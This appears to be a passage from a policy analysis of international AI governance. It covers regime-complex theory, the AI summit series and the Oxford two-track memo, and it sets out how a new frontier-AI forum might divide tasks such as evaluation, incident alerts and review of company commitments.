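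*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* argues that the bodies in a regime complex have to be coherent, effective, accountable and durable, with clear rules and a sound basis in knowledge. Existing climate arrangements did not meet these standards, according to a summary of the work from Harvard's Belfer Center. In a lecture with the same title, Keohane (2010) said that an ideal comprehensive regime would be better, but that a regime complex was the best governments could manage under the political circumstances.

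The same reasoning predicts that several AI bodies will form, because the United States and China want different things from AI governance. It gives much less reason to think those bodies will succeed.

#### When overlapping bodies specialise

Gehring and Faude (2014), in *A theory of emerging order within institutional complexes*, explain why conflicts between overlapping organisations may resolve over time. A government that belongs to two conflicting organisations is affected by the conflict, so even if it prefers one of them, it shares with the other members an interest in a workable arrangement. They argue that the organisations gradually adapt and divide the work. They expect the most sophisticated arrangements where each organisation's supporters are about equally powerful, and they support the theory with two case studies in which members disagreed sharply about who should gain.

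Rules on trade and the environment are one example of such a division. Governments use environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol to decide which products need restrictions. World Trade Organization rules allow exceptions for health and conservation, as long as governments do not use them as disguised protection for their own industries.

This mechanism depends on shared membership. Most members of the Global Partnership on AI also belonged to the OECD, and the two combined their AI work. By contrast, participants in a discussion reported by Tanner and colleagues said that China's World AI Cooperation Organization has no Western signatories. Few governments will belong to both it and the OECD, so few will have a direct reason to stop the two organisations from clashing.

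Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in a 2020 paper whether AI governance should have a single central organisation. Drawing on the history of other international regimes, they found that a central body would have more political power and would spare countries the burden of following many forums. But it could be slow and hard to change, and strict rules might keep countries out. They concluded that a central body could help if it were designed well, but could otherwise be worse than fragmentation. In the meantime, they wanted observers to watch whether the existing bodies were organising themselves. Since then, the OECD merger has reduced duplication, but governments began four more frontier-AI initiatives in late 2026 alone.

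### The Oxford plan for two tracks

Velasco and colleagues' memo on the future of the AI summits, published a week before the Paris summit, has the most detailed plan for fitting a frontier-AI forum among existing organisations. Its authors include Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's preparations for Bletchley, and Don Wallace of Google DeepMind. They know the summits well, although some of them had reasons to judge the first two favourably.

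They considered three scopes, which were frontier safety alone, frontier AI including its benefits, and AI in general. Their plan splits the subjects between two tracks:

| | Track 1 | Track 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Governance and safety of frontier AI | AI in the public interest |
| Participants | A core group of countries, with leading companies as members or observers | A wider group, invited by the host or proposed by the core group |
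| Who sets the agenda | A committee of core members | The host |
| Main product | Political declarations | Other kinds of results |

In their memo, Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing core members by their AI capabilities, expert talent and regulations, and by whether leading developers fall under their jurisdiction. Core members would bid to host the annual summit, which would rotate between regions, and would choose each host two years ahead. Officials would meet between summits to check progress on earlier promises and prepare new ones.

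A small permanent team would keep records from one summit to the next, while each host would add its own staff. The memo rejects a full secretariat for now because it would be expensive and could make the summits less flexible. It adds that placing one inside an existing organisation could reduce trust, since China, for example, does not belong to the OECD.

#### What governments adopted

In July 2026, Velasco and colleagues published an update, *One Year Later*. They welcomed the growth in participation and the naming of hosts through 2028, but found that the series still relied on informal structures. The table combines their judgement with the hosts' later plans.

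| Recommendation | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead, by bidding | Hosts named for 2027 and 2028, with no formal bidding system |
| Keep a small permanent team | Secretariat still ad hoc |
| Separate core and open tracks | Not adopted, and recommended again |
| Have successive hosts plan the agenda together | Agendas still up to the host, but Switzerland wants the next summit to develop its declaration further |
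| Hold technical meetings between summits | Recommended again |

Governments probably made the most progress on naming hosts because doing so early requires little of the other governments. The remaining steps would require each host to give up some control, or other governments to pay for staff. For example, nothing obliges the United Arab Emirates to keep Fabiola Gianotti, the Swiss delegate, for the 2028 summit. Even the choice of hosts remains informal. Swiss officials said in spring 2026 that Japan was also interested in hosting a future summit, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

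### The case for a niche

Before the Paris summit, Lucia Velasco, the memo's lead author, argued for a distinct role for the summits in a GovAI article, *The AI Summit Series*. The article lists six other events that already competed for the attention of senior officials and executives, including the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum. Velasco argues that these officials and executives will stop coming to a summit that offers nothing different. She also argues that as the summit covers more subjects, promises will accumulate and become hard to track.

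She proposes a niche in which companies and civil society take part alongside governments, frontier AI is the main subject, and the agenda follows the work of the safety institutes. To avoid competing with other bodies, organisers would invite their representatives, form partnerships with them and design agendas that build on their work.

This niche has become less distinctive since she wrote. She had argued that a state-focused forum such as the G7 could not have produced the companies' Seoul commitments. But in June 2026 G7 leaders held a formal session with AI executives at Évian, according to Kirton only the second such session with business in the group's 52 years. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) has also set up a commission that brings together heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. The Call for Control and the Paris Call now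 focus on frontier AI too. The summits could still offer a regular meeting on frontier AI that includes China, but only if hosts put the subject back on the agenda.

#### Exclusion and legitimacy

The memo's possible core group has 15 countries and the European Union. It includes China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but no country from Africa or Latin America. All 15 countries attended the Bletchley summit, but the group leaves out 13 others that attended, including Brazil, Kenya, Indonesia and Switzerland. If governments had adopted this list and let only core members host, Switzerland could not have hosted in 2027, even though the memo recommends neutral venues.

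The paper acknowledges that the selection could look elitist and proposes reviewing the criteria from time to time. It argues that a small group can reach decisions, and that poorer countries already have a place in the UN and other bodies with broader agendas. This argument holds if the core group makes promises only about its own behaviour. But if its standards spread to all other countries, as those of the Financial Action Task Force did, those countries will have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

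The second track doesn't fully answer this objection. In the consultations before the UN Dialogue, governments ranked help with building capacity first. The Oxford plan would put that subject in the open track and reserve the political declarations for the other track, so many governments' main concern would get the weaker kind of result.

#### The line between frontier and other AI

A rule that covers only the most capable systems will stop covering dangerous ones as newer systems overtake them. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today could be matched for $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. By then the model would be far from the frontier, but it could still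 help someone make a weapon, and many more people could afford to build it.

Governments could define the forum's scope by what a model can do, regardless of whether newer models are better. Older models would then stay in scope, but more systems would qualify each year, and the forum's work would grow without anyone deciding to widen its mandate. According to the memo, the line it draws may be artificial, but frontier AI is distinctive enough to justify a dedicated track.

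### An illustrative division of five tasks

Instead of choosing a scope in the abstract, governments could go through the work task by task. Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international bodies might perform:

- conducting or supporting safety research
- building agreement on AI's opportunities and risks
- developing frontier AI
- spreading access to it
- setting safety standards
- helping countries apply the standards
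- monitoring compliance
- controlling inputs such as chips

In 2023 they identified existing international efforts for only three of the eight: building agreement, setting standards and controlling inputs. They left open whether new or existing organisations should fill the gaps. Their list has no separate entry for emergencies, although Natorski reports that Maas and Villalobos's survey of 47 proposals for AI institutions included emergency response among its seven categories.

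The table below illustrates this approach with five tasks. It assumes a new forum that has about a dozen staff and counts both the United States and China as members. The forum leaves a task alone if existing bodies do it adequately. It commissions the work if another body has the skills but needs a clearer request or wider participation. It does the work itself only if no existing body is well placed to.

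| Task | Who does it now | What is missing | New forum's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | International AI Safety Report and UN Panel | Confidential evidence from developers | Leave it alone |
| Evaluation methods | Network of safety institutes | China | Commission it |
| Incident notification | OECD for later study, American and Chinese officials for emergencies | A working alert system open to other countries | Run the alerts and commission the records |
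| Review of company commitments | Non-profits, plus some national authorities | An international body that can question companies | Do it |
| Sharing of benefits | UN agencies, China's new organisation and American partnerships | Firm offers and money | Leave it alone |

#### Scientific assessment

A third report on the science would mostly repeat the two existing ones, which have wide government backing. The forum could still ask their authors specific questions. Keohane and Victor describe how the UN's climate panel handles such requests, for example by providing procedures for counting emissions.

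If published research lags too far behind what developers know, that is a reason to give the forum a small scientific team with access to confidential results. Continuity may also be a concern, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue that receives the Panel's reports.

#### Evaluation methods

The safety institutes have the skills, so the forum's job would be to widen participation. China could feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the institutes' network, according to the memo. Tanner and colleagues report that a Chinese state research academy launched its own international evaluation initiative in Geneva in July 2026. The network and China could therefore develop incompatible tests.

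The forum could ask both groups to test the same openly available model with the same instructions and publish the differences. They would not need a developer's permission or access to secret systems. But only governments can decide how dangerous a result has to be before a company must stop, so the forum would have to negotiate those thresholds itself.

Some readers would restrict tests for hacking and biological weapons to allies, because detailed methods could help an attacker. Others would rely less on governments. In the discussion that Tanner et al. reported, participants generally wanted independent evaluators beyond the official institutes, and several wanted testing to continue after release.

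The forum would also have to fit national arrangements for early access to models. The American centre agreed in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June, a presidential order created a separate voluntary scheme, led by the Treasury and security agencies, that gives the government up to 30 days' early access. It is unclear whether the two arrangements will work together, so even a willing American government might struggle to say which office should deal with the forum.

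#### Incident notification

Warning other governments about an emergency requires different arrangements from keeping records for later study. Records need consistent categories, which the OECD is already working on. New York and California have also coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. The forum could ask its members to report incidents and commission the OECD to keep the records.

An alert has to reach the right official within hours. The channel between the United States and China, even once it works, will not cover a hospital in Brazil or a bank in Kenya. The forum could keep a list of officials on duty in each member country and test it with regular drills, which would take only a few staff.

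One reasonable option is to leave alerts to the two governments, because each will probably disclose less if dozens of others are listening. Another is a universal system under the UN. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments agreed within months on a convention for early warning of nuclear accidents, with the International Atomic Energy Agency passing on the information. But AI developers may find it harder to tell when an incident has crossed a border, and a company may not want its government to know about it.

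#### Review of company commitments

No international body checks whether companies keep the promises they made in Seoul. The OECD does not verify what companies tell it, and the safety institutes depend on developers' goodwill. The forum's staff could start by publishing a table of what each company promised, what it has released and which questions it has not answered. Governments could then raise the gaps at the next meeting.

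In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, the non-profit Partnership on AI promised to track past and future summit commitments. Its work could save the forum's staff time, but governments would still need to draw their own conclusions because its partners include major AI companies.

Participants in the July discussion said outsiders could see little of how developers manage risks internally beyond what companies publish. They suggested separating information that companies should make public from information they should share only with evaluators or official institutions. The forum could adopt that distinction, although twelve staff could not audit every developer and would need strict rules to protect confidential information.

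Giving the forum the job of checking whether companies keep their promises is the allocation most open to dispute. The Oxford memo proposes including leading companies in the core group, but companies should not help decide whether they have kept their own promises. Someone who puts enforcement first might leave the job to national regulators, which can impose fines. The forum would then review whether each government supervises its own developers, much as the Financial Action Task Force reviews countries rather than individual banks. That could work better in the long run, but few governments have such a regulator yet.

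#### Sharing of benefits

Many organisations already offer or promise help with AI, so another declaration would add little without funding. The ITU's new commission wants to help the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. China's organisation presents itself as a partner for countries building their own AI, but participants in the July discussion thought it had made few clear commitments and that China's openly released models had done more. The United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement on AI opportunity in June.

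Including benefits could persuade countries to accept safety rules, as in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ho and colleagues suggest that access to frontier AI might encourage countries to join a system of rules, but call the idea speculative. They also note that a system useful for medicine or education may be dangerous if misused, which limits how widely a forum could share it.

Whether the forum should take on benefit-sharing depends on what it needs from countries without frontier developers. If it mainly wants the United States and China to control their companies, other organisations can handle benefit-sharing. If it also wants every country with large data centres to enforce safety rules, it will probably have to offer those countries something in return, and sharing benefits would become part of its main work.

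#### If the United States or China stays out

Most of these choices would change if the United States or China refused to join. Without the United States, the forum could still compare what American companies publish, but the companies would have less reason to answer its questions. Without China, joint work on evaluation would be much like the existing network's, and the forum could not pass warnings between the two countries most likely to misread an incident.

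If the United States and China both stayed out, the remaining governments would have little need for a new organisation. Keohane and Victor point out that building on an existing body is easier than starting a new club, although the existing body's membership is harder to change. The governments could give the institute network a budget for joint tests and ask the OECD to follow up on companies' reports, while keeping a place open for both countries.
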